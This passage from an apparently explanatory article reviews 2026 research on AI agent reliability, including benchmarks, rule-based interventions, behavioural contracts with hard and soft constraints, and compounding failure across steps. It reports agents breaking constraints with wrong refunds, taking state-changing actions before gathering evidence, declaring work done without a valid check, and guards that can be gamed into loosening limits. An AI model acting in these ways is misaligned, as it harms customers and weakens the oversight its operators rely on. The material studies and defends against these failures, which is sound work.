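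The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, after dropping the 24 that contained errors. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded requests, altered data formats and a 20% chance of injected tool faults.

Over two years of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents handled tool faults well, but many were sensitive to the wording of a request. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different sequence, which matters for rules such as "look up the order first". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

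Newer models broke fewer constraints. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which a coded guard can often catch by comparing the amount with a record. But the researchers didn't test any guards, and they relied on a language model to identify the violations. They also tried only one agent setup on each benchmark, so other setups might give different results.

### Newer models still act before they check

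In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two newer, stronger models than those experiments used, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. A program checks whether the agent obtained the required evidence before each state-changing call. When the agent should change nothing, it must still investigate first, so an agent that refuses everything would fail.

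| Type of case | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action, without carrying it out | 97.7% | 96.5% |
| Investigate, then correctly take no action | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| Take several actions in a fixed sequence | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 65.9% | 64.4% |

These results come from running each model in its developer's own coding agent, Claude Code or Codex. Both models' overall scores were about 4 points lower when they ran in the same agent program.

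The models were very good at judging an action but much worse at gathering the evidence for one themselves. They often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had enough evidence. Once they had the evidence for a single action, they usually carried out the action correctly. A guard could refuse a refund attempted before the lookup, but it can't make an agent resume an investigation it has abandoned.

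### FIRE's rules for unfinished work

An agent can also fail without proposing anything forbidden. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes one failure in which a coding agent writes a working server and finishes after checking that the server responds. The server then shuts down with the agent's shell session, so it is no longer running when the test starts.

Agarwal and Jain, of the company Failproof AI, turned such failures into rules for agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks:

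1. They ran the agent twice on each task without any rules.
2. They looked for failures where the agent seemed able to do the task but had left out a step or damaged its own work.
3. They grouped these failures by cause.
4. For each cause, they wrote a rule that specifies which tasks it covers, what state triggers it and what the agent should do instead.
5. They tried each rule on tasks where it should apply and on similar ones where it shouldn't, then revised or dropped the rules that didn't work.
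6. They froze the remaining rules before the main test.

The server rule covers tasks whose description requires a server to stay reachable. If the agent tries to finish before starting the server in a separate session and then testing it, the software adds an instruction to do both. Two of FIRE's rules deny a command, but the rest add instructions, which the agent can ignore. An equivalent rule for the refund shop could apply when a refund times out and the agent tries to end the conversation. It would add an instruction to look up the order again before telling the customer that the money is on its way.

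Any interruption might make an agent recheck its work and find its mistake. To test this, the researchers compared the rules with generic messages on the 14 tasks the rules covered, and ran each task twice in each condition. The last column leaves out four attempts per condition that the researchers' program couldn't classify.

| Condition | Attempts that succeeded (of 28) | Attempts with the intended behaviour (of 24) |
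|---|---|---|
| FIRE's rules | 17 | 22 |
| No rules | 11 | 11 |
| A generic review message at the same moments | 10 | 13 |
| An instruction to verify the result, on every task | 11 | 14 |
| An instruction to reconsider, on every task | 12 | 12 |

The content of the rules seems to matter more than the interruption. But the main comparison, between the rules and the generic message at the same moments, falls just short of significance (p = 0.061), and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 to 46 points. The researchers also developed the rules on the benchmark that supplied the test tasks, so the effect on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

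With the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64 of the benchmark's 87 usable tasks on both attempts, up from 56 without them. The number it solved at least once changed by only one. For two cheaper models, the number solved on both attempts rose from 48 to 53 and from 44 to 47. The rules therefore seem to make the agent more consistent at tasks it can already do, though the gains for individual models are uncertain.

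### Contracts that allow for recovery

Refusing a call works for a limit that the agent must never exceed. For less serious requirements, a developer may prefer to let the agent make a mistake and correct it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates the two kinds of requirement. A contract keeps the preconditions and invariants of design by contract, and adds governance policies (what the agent may do or spend) and recovery steps. The invariants and governance policies can be hard or soft. For the refund shop, a contract could include:

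| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The customer has signed in |
| Hard constraint | No refund exceeds the price paid |
| Soft constraint | A message about a refund includes the expected date |
| Recovery | Send the customer the missing date |

A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract. A soft violation is acceptable if the agent recovers in time. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, the contract requires compliance only with a certain probability. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the full definition. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if both of these are true of its sessions:

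- With probability at least p, it breaks no hard constraint at any turn.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k turns.

Suppose a contract has five soft constraints, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 3. The agent may break one soft constraint at a time. If it breaks two, it has three turns to get back to one or none. At least 95% of sessions must meet this condition, and at least 95% must have no hard violation.

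Allowing for recovery makes sense for a missing date but not for a payment to a stranger, because a later step may not get the money back. The choice of p also matters more for hard constraints. With p = 0.95, a shop could have a hard violation in one in 20 sessions and still satisfy the contract.

Bhardwaj also models drift, the tendency of an agent's behaviour to move away from the contract during a long session. Drift is a score from 0 to 1 that combines broken constraints with changes in the mix of actions. If it grows at rate α and recovery reduces it at rate γ, it settles around α/γ on average. The paper's design criterion is γ > α, which keeps average drift below 1, but this is a weak requirement because the score can't exceed 1 anyway. A developer would want γ to be several times α, and would also have to check that real sessions behave as the model assumes.

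In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, the agents met between 88% and 100% of hard constraints, depending on the model. The rate of successful recovery varied much more, from 17% to 100%, and was highest for the strongest models. The monitor also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that went undetected without a contract, but this doesn't show that the agents behaved better.

### When recovery loosens a limit

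An automatic recovery step might fix a problem by relaxing a rule. Suppose the shop's staff review every refund above $50, and a recovery step raises that threshold to $100 whenever the queue gets too long. A dishonest customer could fill the queue with small claims, wait for the threshold to rise, and then collect a $90 refund that nobody reviews.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes as a general principle that automatic interventions may tighten limits or stop the agent, but only a human operator may loosen a limit. Otherwise, an attacker could provoke the system into lowering its own defences.

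The definition of a behavioural contract partly answers this, because it allows recovery only for soft constraints. The $50 threshold would be safe if the developer had made it a hard constraint. Recovery steps can include tool calls, which should pass through the same guard as the agent's other calls. Recovery steps also shouldn't have permission to edit the rules.

Never loosening limits automatically also means that if the system tightens one too far, it keeps refusing legitimate requests until someone notices. In the worked example, that could push the guard past 5.3%, the point at which it starts to lower the success rate. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge the problem of over-restriction but haven't yet measured how often it would happen.

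### Reliability over several steps

If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. If the steps aren't independent, the chance can be as low as 90%, because the ten 1% failure rates add up to 10% when no two steps fail in the same run. It can be as high as 99% if all ten steps fail in the same runs.

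Bhardwaj and colleagues state the general rule. For m steps with success rates p₁ to pₘ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ chance that every step succeeds ≤ the lowest of the rates

| Steps | Success rate per step | Minimum | If independent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |

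The independence assumption makes little difference when steps are very reliable, but when they are less reliable, the minimum can fall to zero, which is no use for judging the agent. If the 99% is each step's success rate in runs where all the earlier steps succeeded, multiplying the rates gives the exact answer, whether or not the steps are independent.

A guard's wrong refusals accumulate in the same way. Suppose a guard wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, independently, and a single wrong refusal ruins a task. The guard then ruins 4.9% of five-call tasks and 5.9% of six-call tasks. With the other numbers from the worked example, it would raise the success rate on five-call tasks but lower it on six-call tasks.

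The most direct way to measure a process's reliability is to run it repeatedly from start to finish and count the successes. When that isn't possible, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest overall reliability consistent with how often groups of steps succeed together. On data from a four-step process, this lower bound was only 24.6% when they used measurements of single steps and pairs, and rose to 41.2% when they added groups of three.

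They advise against filling the gap with a statistical model of how failures are related. In one example, three steps each succeed 60% of the time and any two both succeed 46.5% of the time, so the chance that all three succeed could be from 33.0% to 46.5%. A standard model gives 39.2%, and more data of the same kind would make that estimate look more precise even if the true figure were 33.0%.

Assuming that failures are independent is more dangerous when a second agent is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, just as it is when the same safeguard runs twice. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption in 18,000 runs where one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small 24B, they failed together in 90% of the runs where at least one failed. If their failures were independent, that share would be about 24%, based on the failure rate of about 39%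 that the paper reports for agents sharing a model. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, because a bad result from the first agent can cause the second to fail.

Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another company made no significant further difference. If the refund shop wants a second model to check goodwill payments, it should therefore use a different model from the agent's and measure how often the two make the same mistake.
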